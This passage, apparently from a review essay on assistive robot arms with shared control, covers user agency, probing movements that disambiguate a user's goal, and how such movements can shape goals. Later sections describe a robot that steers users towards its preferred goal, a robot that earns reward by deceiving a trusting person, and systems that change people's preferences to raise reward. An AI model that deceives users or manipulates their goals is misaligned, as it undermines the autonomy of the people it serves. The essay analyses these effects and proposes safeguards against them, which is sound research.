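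This user may not feel less in control. They may have pushed left only because the mode had no better option, and the diagonal motion would then be closer to what they wanted than the leftward motion they commanded. Collier's participants had a joystick that could command all three directions at once, so the study can't show whether people who use control modes would feel less in control.

### Strong help and timid help

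In their experiment with the robot HERB, Dragan and Srinivasa varied how strongly the robot helped, how difficult the task was, and whether the robot had the right target. Timid help never took control away from the user, while aggressive help could take over completely.

All eight student participants preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot had the right target, and they clearly preferred timid help when it had the wrong one. On easy tasks with the right target, some chose timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

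The time saved explained part of these preferences. Its correlation with the strength of preference was 0.66, and some people felt more strongly than the time difference would suggest. Aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower on average, but in an experiment where the robot had the wrong target half the time. With a robot that is usually right, aggressive help might well be faster.

Dragan and Srinivasa used task difficulty to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A study by You and Hauser had found aggressive help better, while Kim and colleagues had found that users preferred manual control. The explanation is plausible, but Kim's participants also had spinal cord injuries and, as Collier and colleagues report, took part over three weeks. Full autonomy took them significantly less effort, yet their average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Familiarity or the wish to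 do things unaided could explain this result just as well as task difficulty.

### What people want from a feeding robot

*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory study in which a JACO arm fed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments, nine of whom had spinal cord injuries in the neck. One participant had access to a Kinova arm and said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth by manual control would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

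In the low-autonomy mode, the user picked a fruit, then the robot asked how to skewer it, at what angle to bring it to the mouth, and when. In each of three partly autonomous modes, the robot made one of those decisions itself. The study is therefore one of the few sources of evidence on how disabled users feel about a robot that asks questions, although the questions were about how to do the task, not which object the user wanted.

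Participants agreed that answering all the questions took more effort than full autonomy, which they had tried earlier. Removing one question did not noticeably reduce that effort. Their ratings of control, effort and willingness to use the robot daily did not differ significantly between the modes, but they tended to favour low autonomy over partial autonomy for daily use.

This result doesn't show that users are indifferent to autonomy. With ten people, a comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. Even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out every movement, so the study didn't compare answering questions with steering the robot.

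The six participants with the most limited movement gave higher ratings on the autonomy questions than the other four (p < 0.03). They also rated the robot as more useful overall, and the gap between the two groups did not change significantly from mode to mode. These six therefore seem to have been more positive about the robot in general, rather than specifically wanting more autonomy.

Individual comments differed more than the averages. One participant disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command. Another preferred autonomy but suggested that the robot ask how to proceed after a failure, which would limit its questions to when the answer matters. People said they would tolerate failure in about 30% of pick-ups and about 25% of transfers to the mouth. Nobody noticed when the robot's approach was deliberately delayed by five seconds.

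The way a robot asks also matters. Participants rated voice control above a web page when they ate alone, but they rated the web page higher on most questions when they ate and talked with a caregiver. One said that the voice interface interrupted the conversation. A robot may therefore do better to ask a question such as "Fork or mug?" aloud when the user is eating alone and on a screen when there are guests.

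Who programs a robot may affect users' sense of control as much as how autonomous the robot is. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants rated robots with four levels of autonomy and ranked them for various household tasks. A robot that users had programmed themselves largely preserved their sense of agency, even though it acted autonomously. Whether a third party was involved in programming or operating the robot was one of the two main influences on agency. Participants cared much more about control when the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

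### What to expect when the robot moves to learn

These findings suggest that active disambiguation could lower the sense of agency even when it works. It is meant to make the robot confident sooner, and under blending a confident robot takes more control. In the turn-taking study, Gopinath and colleagues found that the robot assisted more strongly towards the correct goal with disambiguation. If Collier's result carries over, those users should have felt less agency on their own turns.

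Collier and colleagues cite several experiments outside assistive robotics that give reason to doubt this. In these experiments, more automation raised the sense of agency. In one, people took credit for improvements that came from assistance, even though they knew they were being assisted. Users of a disambiguating robot might likewise feel that they had steered well.

The probing movement is a more obvious problem. If the user has paused at (1,3), one step short of the mug, and the robot moves the hand to (0,4) to learn more, the user sees a movement they did not command, which brings the hand no closer to the mug. The comparator model predicts a loss of agency here. Collier's angle would not measure this loss, because there is no user command to compare with the motion. The angle would also not detect an unnoticed mode switch. If a puff meant as "forward" moves the hand right, the arm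 has followed the command the device registered, so the angle is zero even though the hand has moved at 90 degrees to the direction the user intended.

Dragan and Srinivasa's results suggest that these probing movements should be small. A probe in the wrong direction looks to the user like help towards the wrong target, and people wanted that help to be timid. The results also suggest that people will accept more intervention from the robot when steering is hard. A sip-and-puff user who needs many inputs for each reach has more to gain from a probe than someone with a three-axis joystick.

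Users might also accept probes more readily if they decide when the robot may make them. Most of Gopinath and Argall's participants preferred having a button to request a revealing mode, though only half called it user-friendly. Alternatively, users could change a setting once, for instance to allow probes when eating alone and forbid them when holding a hot drink. This would fit the finding about robots that users program themselves and wouldn't add a button press to every reach.

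Legible assistance increases the mismatch between command and motion because it exaggerates the robot's steps. Suppose the user at (0,0) pushes forward, and the robot has 51% of the control and favours the mug. If the robot steps directly towards the mug, the hand moves 7 degrees to the right of the command. If the robot steps 60 degrees to the right, the hand moves 31 degrees to the right of the command. Liu and colleagues' participants still rated legible assistance as far more intuitive than ordinary assistance, although it should feel worse judged by the angle alone. They may have accepted the larger mismatch because it was informative. Liu and colleagues did not ask about agency, but the complaint that the strongest setting was too assertive may mean that some people had lost their sense of it.

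Two studies directly compared a robot that moves to learn what the user wants with one that only moves to help. In the turn-taking study, moving to learn reduced effort but not perceived workload, and people rated the robot that only moved to help as more helpful. Brooks and Szafir found trade-offs between the two kinds of robot for users who were busy with something else. The turn-taking study did not measure agency, so it did not test the prediction that moving to learn lowers users' sense of agency.

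### Who took part, and for how long

The table compares the main studies of disambiguation and legible assistance with one study of a displayed belief.

| Study | People | Comparison | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and Argall (choosing a mode) | 8 | Manual mode switching | About 30 minutes |
| Gopinath and colleagues (taking turns) | 9 | Robot that moves to the likeliest goal | Some, length not stated |
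| Liu and colleagues (legible assistance) | 20 on a screen, 15 with an arm | Same assistance without exaggeration | Not stated |
| Hoegerman and colleagues (displayed belief) | 10 and 12 with an arm | No display, or a display with the standard update | Some, length not stated |

None of these papers reports a participant with a motor impairment. Collier and colleagues warn that their results can't be applied directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently, and the same caution applies here. Ten of the twelve people in Hoegerman and colleagues' final study had used robots before, which probably helped them understand the percentages more quickly.

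Small studies are normal in this field. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no formal user study, and the median among the larger evaluations was ten. The most common measure was the NASA workload questionnaire, which covers effort and frustration but not who seemed to be moving the robot.

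Larger studies with disabled users are possible. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues tested another form of shared control with 24 people who had limited upper-limb mobility. The participants completed 81 trials of a realistic everyday task using three input devices. Kane Styler and colleagues' 2025 study had twelve power wheelchair users, and Henry has steered a robot in his own home. None of this work tested probing or legible assistance.

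For a designer, the most practical question is whether an unsure robot should probe, exaggerate its motion or ask. The studies in the table also leave this unanswered, because none of them compared all three. A fair test would use the same inference method and input device throughout, measure the effort of answering as well as steering, and include questions about users' sense of agency after every reach. It would also need trials in which the robot has the wrong goal, because users' preferences changed sharply in that condition in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment.

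Such a test would have to last longer than an afternoon. A sideways nudge that looks like a mistake on the first day may make sense by the tenth, once the user has learned that stronger help follows. But users could also get better at steering with practice and need the robot less. Kim's participants used their robot arm for three weeks, and at the end those steering by hand were still more satisfied.

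## Where eliciting a goal becomes shaping it

A robot can change which object users end up with even when they feel in full control of the arm. Suppose a robot moves its hand to find out whether the user wants the fork or the mug. The robot has elicited a goal if the user wanted the mug all along and still goes for it, but it has shaped the goal if the user takes the fork because the hand is now close to it. The user's inputs can look the same in both cases.

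### Three effects of one movement

A movement by the robot can affect what happens next in three ways:

- It changes what an input reveals. This is the only effect that active disambiguation aims for.
- It changes what each goal costs to reach, in time, presses and mode switches. From (0,4) each object is one step away, while from (-1,3) the fork is one step away and the mug is three.
- It changes what the user wants. Someone who hadn't decided may settle on the fork when the hand stops beside it, or suspect that the robot has a reason to avoid the mug.

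The robot can rarely make a user's inputs more revealing without also changing how much effort it takes to reach each goal. Even a mode switch can do this. If the hand is at (1,0), in line with the mug, a user in forward-back mode can reach the mug without switching. If the robot puts them in left-right mode to learn more, they have to switch back. A user who wants the fork needs one switch either way.

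### A test for shaping

One possible test, proposed here and not in the studies, is whether the user would have pursued the same goal if the robot had not moved. If so, the robot elicited the goal, and if not, it shaped the goal, whether or not anyone intended that.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a similar comparison for AI systems in general. They write $\theta_t$ for everything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes at time $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A system that follows policy $\pi$ influences the person if

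$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing and $H$ is the number of time steps. The test proposed here is broader, because it also counts a user whose preferences stay the same but who takes the fork because it has become easier to reach.

Both comparisons allow for ordinary changes of mind. If the user was going to switch from the fork to the mug anyway, the robot did not cause the switch. "Not moving" is harder to define for a robot that assists all the time. It could mean that the hand stays still, that the robot keeps blending, or that it moves towards both objects, as under hindsight optimization. The fairest baseline for judging a probe is probably what the robot would have done if it had not needed information. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard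 to define, and argue that designers should be more cautious about influence in those cases.

A researcher can't observe the same reach both with and without a probe, so they would have to probe at random and compare how often people take each object. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small shift, such as from 50% to 60% taking the fork, they would need about 390 independent reaches in each condition. Finding the same rates in both conditions wouldn't prove that the probe had no effect, because users who switch to the fork can cancel out users who switch to the mug.

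### Why disambiguation looks harmless

The argument that disambiguation only elicits goals has four premises: the user's goal is fixed before the robot moves, the user model still describes how people steer from the new position, the move doesn't change how hard each goal is to reach compared with the others, and the user can easily undo the move. If all four are true, the user's next press expresses a goal they already had.

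The premises about effort and undoing matter because few goals are completely fixed. Someone who only slightly prefers the mug may switch to a nearby fork, while someone determined to get the mug won't.

### Has the user already decided?

Gopinath and colleagues give a general formula that allows the user's goal to change, but they then assume that it stays fixed. They also assigned the goals in their user study and marked them in red on the screen, so the study could not have detected shaping.

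In real use, when a robot assigns equal probability to two goals, the user may have chosen one without their inputs showing it, or they may still be deciding. The robot probes in both cases. Gopinath and colleagues expect disambiguation to be most useful early in a task, when the robot is least certain, but that is also when users are most likely to be undecided.

*Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test of whether a robot's early movements change people's choices. People sat across from a robot arm and chose from three bins of unfamiliar sweets, which they could keep. An eye tracker estimated which bin they preferred. After five seconds, the robot moved towards that bin for one group, towards the bin they seemed to like least for another, and not at all for a third. They then pressed a button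 to choose. The analysis covers 99 people, 33 in each group.

The researchers did not ask people beforehand what they wanted, because the question might have changed the answer. They had to rely on gaze, which was a weak guide. In an earlier trial without early movement, gaze predicted the choice 44% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the final trial, it did no better than chance for the group that saw no movement.

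Neither kind of movement changed choices significantly (p = 0.612 towards the preferred bin and p = 0.751 towards the least preferred). The paper's test statistics don't match these p-values, but those statistics aren't significant either. When the robot moved towards the predicted favourite, 42% of people took it, compared with 33% when the robot stayed still. With 33 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the share rose to at least about 67%. So it rules out a very strong pull, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

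The written comments suggest that some people did reconsider. One felt the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin, and said this made them switch from the bin they had originally wanted. Another briefly thought of rejecting the sweet the robot had moved towards, but kept it to make the robot's job easier. If some people follow the robot and others defy it, the totals will understate how many it affected.

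Newman and colleagues also cite a study by Durdu and colleagues, in which robots that moved around a room reportedly changed the intentions of 68% of 15 participants. An algorithm inferred those intentions from where people were and how they stood, so the figure depends on its accuracy. The effect weakened as people got used to the robots.

### Does the user model survive the move?

When a robot's model of the user is wrong, the robot starts helping towards the wrong object, and the user may go along with it.

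The standard update also contains an assumption about shaping. It carries the old belief $b(g)$ over to the new position unchanged. If the robot's movement $a$ changes some people's goals, the correct belief before the next input is

$$b'(g)=\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g',a)\,b(g')$$

This resembles the transition matrix for users who change their minds, except that the chance of switching goals depends on what the robot has just done. To use the formula, a designer would need to know how often each robot movement changes each goal, which no study of assistive arms has measured.

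### Do small costs change choices?

Experiments on arm movements suggest that people tend to favour whatever is easier to reach. Pierrieau, Lepage and Bernier (2021), in *Action Costs Rapidly and Automatically Interfere with Reward-Based Decision-Making*, had 22 people reach for one of two targets, one in a physically easier direction than the other. When only the harder target earned money, movements that began within 350 milliseconds veered towards the easier one. People needed another 150 milliseconds to do as well as they did when the easier target paid, and the bias reduced their earnings.

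Assarioti, van Beers and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Distance Influences Perceptual Decisions*, found a similar bias in judgements. Their 24 participants decided which way a cloud of dots was moving, or which of two patterns was more upright, and answered by sliding a stylus to a button about 15 or 39 centimetres away. Their answers leaned towards the nearer button, although they could see the distances in advance. In *Perceptual decisions are biased by the cost to act*, extra effort in responding by hand still biased people's judgements when they later answered by voice. However, Assarioti and colleagues mention an experiment by Manzone and Welsh in which a resistance band on the hand did not affect judgements.

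All of these were quick laboratory tasks, and none involved choosing between things to eat or drink. Pierrieau and colleagues found that the bias faded when people had more time, and a joystick user usually has several seconds. But the differences in effort are much larger with an assistive arm, where one mode switch can take longer than the whole reach in these experiments, so a user who takes the closer object may simply be making a sensible choice.

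### A preference for forks that the user doesn't have

Suppose the hand is at (0,0), the user is in forward-back mode, each unit of travel takes 1.5 seconds, and each mode switch takes 2 seconds. Either object would take 9.5 seconds to reach. The user slightly prefers the mug and would wait up to 1 second longer for it, so without interference they would fetch the mug.

The robot moves the hand to (-1,3) and selects left-right mode. Under Gopinath and colleagues' user model, this state is informative because a user who wants the mug would press "right" and one who wants the fork would switch modes. But the fork is now 3.5 seconds away and the mug 6.5. Taking the fork saves 3 seconds, and the user's preference for the mug is worth only 1 second, so the user switches modes and takes the fork.

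By the test above, the robot has shaped the goal, although the user still likes the mug better. The robot records that the user wanted the fork. If it estimates preferences by counting past choices, starting from one imaginary choice of each object, it will begin the next meal 67% confident that the user wants the fork. When the user pushes forward, a robot with Gopinath and Argall's blending rule would take 47% of the control and pull the hand towards the fork. That makes the user more likely to end up with the fork again, which the robot would record as another choice of the fork.

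The choice shows only that the user doesn't prefer the mug to the fork enough to spend 3 more seconds reaching it. If they had taken the mug, the robot would have learned much more, because they would have spent the extra time to get it. A robot could avoid the error by recording how long each object would have taken to reach when the user chose.

Including the robot's own travel time, the fork arrived about 1.3 seconds sooner than the mug would have, which slightly more than made up for the user getting their second choice. The harm comes later, when the robot acts on a preference the user doesn't have.

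### Less uncertainty without learning

A robot can become more certain about what its users want just by making their goals more alike. Suppose half of users want the fork and half want the mug, and the robot makes a movement that leads 60% of those who want the mug to take the fork instead. Now 80% of users choose the fork, and the uncertainty about a user's goal has fallen from 1 bit to 0.72 bits before the robot has received any input.

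If the next press then reveals the user's current goal perfectly, the uncertainty falls to zero. This looks like complete success, but three in eight of the people who now choose the fork originally wanted the mug. Write $g_0$ for the goal before the robot moved and $u$ for the press. The robot has learned

$$I(u;g_0)=1-0.8\times0.954\approx0.24\text{ bits}$$

about the original goal, where 0.954 is the entropy of a 5/8 to 3/8 belief. It is certain about what the user is doing and has learned less than a quarter of what there was to know about what they wanted.

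Gopinath and colleagues' robot would not choose a movement for this reason. It calculates its score with the belief held fixed until an input arrives, so the first 0.28 bits don't count. But if a designer rewarded a robot for any fall in entropy and let it model how its movements change goals, the robot would score well by choosing movements that make everyone want the same thing. Sadigh and colleagues' driving reward also counts any fall in entropy, and it avoids this problem only because their model assumes that the driver's state stays fixed.

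### Is it a nudge?

Gopinath and colleagues call their method nudging, a term they take from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge*. In their paraphrase, a nudge changes how choices are presented in order to influence behaviour predictably, without removing any options or making the alternatives more costly.

The comparison is only partly apt. Nudges in public policy are usually meant to affect what people choose, such as a healthier lunch. Gopinath and colleagues want to affect which button a user presses without changing the user's goal. Calling both nudging blurs the distinction between shaping a goal and eliciting it.

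Some disambiguating moves also don't meet the definition of a nudge. The mode switch at (1,0) makes the mug harder to reach, because the user has to switch back. The move from (0,0) to (-1,3) is less clear, because it brings both objects closer, but the fork more so. If the definition concerns the effort each object takes, this move is a nudge, because neither takes more than before. It isn't a nudge if the definition concerns the difference in effort between the objects. That difference decided what the user took in the example, so it is the better standard for a robot.

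### A robot that changes goals on purpose

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that deliberately shapes the user's goal. The design assumes that users sometimes choose badly, for example by picking an unstable grasp or stacking a heavy item on a fragile one. The robot leads users who seem willing to follow towards the goal it rates as better, but gives in if they insist on their own.

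The user model has one main parameter, adaptability, written $\alpha$ (unrelated to the robot's share of control). If the user's goal is $g_h$ and the robot appears to be heading for a different goal $g_r$, then

$$P(g'\mid\alpha,g_h,g_r)=\begin{cases}\alpha & g'=g_r\\ 1-\alpha & g'=g_h\end{cases}$$

where $g'$ is the user's goal at the next step. At $\alpha=0$ the user never changes, and at $\alpha=1$ they always follow the robot. If the robot's direction is unclear, the user is less likely to switch. The model assumes that people judge the robot's goal from its recent movements, and the experiment used only the latest one.

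The robot gets a reward of 11 for reaching the better goal and 10 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.32 for each step on which it clearly disagrees with the user. Three such steps add up to a loss of 0.96, just under the extra reward of 1, so the robot can disagree for about three steps and still get a higher total reward by reaching the better goal.

The robot also elicits how adaptable the user is, meaning how easily they give way, by disagreeing and watching the response. In the model, this adaptability, $\alpha$, can take five values from 0 to 1. If all five start out equally likely, the average is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 after the user ignores one clear disagreement, and to 0.17 after a second.

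In the experiment, 51 people used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table with a robot arm. Each person said which bottle they wanted to remove first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the "better" one. Everyone did the task three times. With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the other bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. With a robot that only helped them get what they wanted, 2 of 17 switched. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0004). Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

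This is the strongest evidence that an assistive arm's movements can change which goal people pursue. However, participants probably had little reason to care which bottle went first, and a thirsty person who wants the mug might resist the arm's influence for longer.

Trust in the adaptive robot was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and not significantly lower than trust in the robot that only helped. A third group, whose robot went for the better bottle whatever they did, trusted it less (p = 0.010). That comparison may not be entirely fair, because the paper says the researchers told the other two groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs, but doesn't mention telling the third group.

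A robot has good reason to guide people when it has information that they lack. If the fork is about to slip from the gripper, most users would rather get the mug than have the robot drop the fork. People can also welcome help choosing. In *Relational Appliances* (2026), a talking robot inside a refrigerator suggested snacks. In 20 interviews, many participants were glad to let it narrow the options and felt the final choice was still theirs.

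But the refrigerator robot made its suggestions openly, and refusing one took no physical effort. The robot arm gives no reason for its choice, and users can refuse only by steering against it, which makes adaptability hard to interpret. Someone who is tired, or who steers with a sip-and-puff straw, may stop resisting because it is exhausting. The model would class them as adaptable and lead them more often. A warning that the fork is slipping would let them decide for themselves.

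In simulation, even stubborn users ($\alpha=0$) sometimes ended up at the robot's preferred goal. They had begun by pressing "forward", which suited both goals. By the time the robot inferred that they would not give in, it was already close to its preferred goal and continued to it.

The numbers 11 and 10 don't indicate who benefits from the better goal. The robot would behave the same way whether the second bottle was safer for the user or merely more convenient for the manufacturer. Carroll and colleagues note more generally that changing the story around an example can make mathematically identical influence seem desirable or objectionable.

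### Taking advantage of the user's trust

People often infer a robot's abilities and goals from its movements. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how a robot could exploit this. In one example, a person and a robot set a table. Both aim to get plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one. The person assumes that carrying is hard for the robot and fetches two more plates.

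In the calculated version, an honest robot would bring four plates in two trips, earning a reward of 2.4 for itself and 4 for the person. A robot that misleads the person gets 2.8, while the person gets 2 and the table has only three plates. Nobody programmed the deception, which followed from maximizing the robot's reward with a model of a trusting person.

Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pendulum together with a robot. In one condition, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start of each trial to get the person to take over. People steered for more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright less. They wrongly concluded that the robot was not trying to keep it upright, yet felt they understood this robot about as well as the one that simply helped (5.05 and 5.45 out of 7, p = 0.38). So asking users whether they understand a robot may not reveal that it has misled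 them.

Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where robots that help too much can leave patients with too little to do. A patient might well agree to it in advance, which would make it much easier to defend.

When a robot moves to find out which object a user wants, it can unintentionally mislead them. Suppose the user wants a mug, and the robot's hand stops beside a fork. If the user assumes that every movement serves a goal, they may conclude that the mug is out of reach. If they then settle for the fork, the robot has changed their goal by giving them false information.

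### Preferences that outlast the reach

The influence can grow when a robot serves the same person for months. Carroll and colleagues show that if a designer rewards a system for how satisfied people are at each moment, the system may earn more reward by changing what satisfies them. In their example, a person dislikes being shown conspiracy theories at first but comes to enjoy them. The first exposure scores -100 and each later one scores 100, so the total reward is positive from the third step.

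An arm that grips forks well but sometimes drops mugs could have a similar incentive to steer the user away from mugs. This might annoy the user at one meal, but if they came to prefer forks, every later meal would go more smoothly. Planning only one press ahead removes this incentive, but a robot could still influence the user in ways that benefit it immediately, as the entropy example shows.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. Serving people's initial preferences can hold them to choices they have outgrown, while serving the preferences they end up with leaves the system free to change what they want. All eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

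One of the cautious objectives, called unambiguous desirability, works quite well for the fork and the mug. It permits an action only if every version of the user would be at least as well off as with inaction. It permits moving the hand from (0,0) to (0,4) and selecting left-right mode, because the user then reaches either object in 7.5 seconds instead of 9.5, counting the robot's travel. It rules out moving to (-1,3), because a user who still wants the mug would wait 11.2 seconds.

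### Comparing the safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to choose probes that leave the relative costs alone. Write $T_g(s)$ for the time the user needs to reach goal $g$ from state $s$, $s_0$ for the state before the probe and $s_1$ for the state after it. The robot could use only probes for which

$$\Big|\big[T_{\text{fork}}(s_1)-T_{\text{mug}}(s_1)\big]-\big[T_{\text{fork}}(s_0)-T_{\text{mug}}(s_0)\big]\Big|\le\delta$$

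If $\delta$ is half a second, time alone can change a user's choice only if that user was within half a second of being indifferent. The table uses the same travel and switching times as before and leaves out the robot's own travel.

| State before | State after | Time to fork (s) | Time to mug (s) | Shift towards fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), forward-back | (0,4), left-right | 9.5 → 1.5 | 9.5 → 1.5 | none |
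| (0,0), forward-back | (-1,3), left-right | 9.5 → 3.5 | 9.5 → 6.5 | 3 s |
| (1,3), forward-back | (0,4), left-right | 6.5 → 1.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 5 s |

The probe from (0,0) to (0,4) is neutral and highly informative. A position midway between the objects isn't always neutral, though. In the last row, which is the earlier case of a user one step short of the mug, the probe removes the advantage the user had built up. A robot with this safeguard would have to leave the hand where it was and perhaps ask a question instead. The times should also be specific to each user, since a mode switch that takes one person 1 second may take another 5.

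A user may mistake a probe for advice even if it makes no goal harder to reach than another. To help prevent this, the robot could give a short signal with the probe that means "I'm not sure which one you want". The wording matters because a screen that shows the fork at 60% may look like a recommendation. This disclosure doesn't change how hard each goal is to reach, though. In the bottle experiment, the people who switched knew that the robot might not follow their inputs.

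Making a probe easy to reverse protects people who strongly object to it. It barely helps a user who prefers the mug by 1 second, because any way of undoing the move takes longer than that. Returning the hand from (-1,3) to (0,0) and starting again would take about 14 seconds, while carrying on to the mug takes 6.5 seconds. Gopinath and colleagues' robot also finishes its turn before the user can respond, and a sip-and-puff device has no spare signal for an undo command. Stopping a probe as soon as the user gives any input would be simpler, and would help most when the user already knows what they want.

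A penalty on induced change would target shaping itself. The robot could subtract from each probe's score

$$\mu\sum_g P(g\mid\text{probe})\,\log_2\frac{P(g\mid\text{probe})}{P(g\mid\text{no probe})}$$

where the probabilities are the shares of users who would pursue each goal, and $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. For the movement that shifts users from 50/50 to 80/20, the sum is 0.28 bits. With $\mu=1$, the penalty exactly cancels the fall in uncertainty that came from changing people's goals.

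The bottle experiment instead penalizes the robot for disagreeing with the user. The penalty stops as soon as the user gives in, so it is smallest with the people who are easiest to lead. A penalty on induced change would count their switch against the robot. It would also discourage helpful changes, such as steering someone away from a fork that is about to slip, so a designer would need to allow exceptions for safety.

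To calculate this penalty, the robot needs to know what people would have chosen without the probe. It could leave some reaches unprobed at random and compare the results, but detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take 780 reaches. At three reaches a day, one user would need almost nine months to provide them, and their tastes could easily change in that time for reasons unrelated to the probes.
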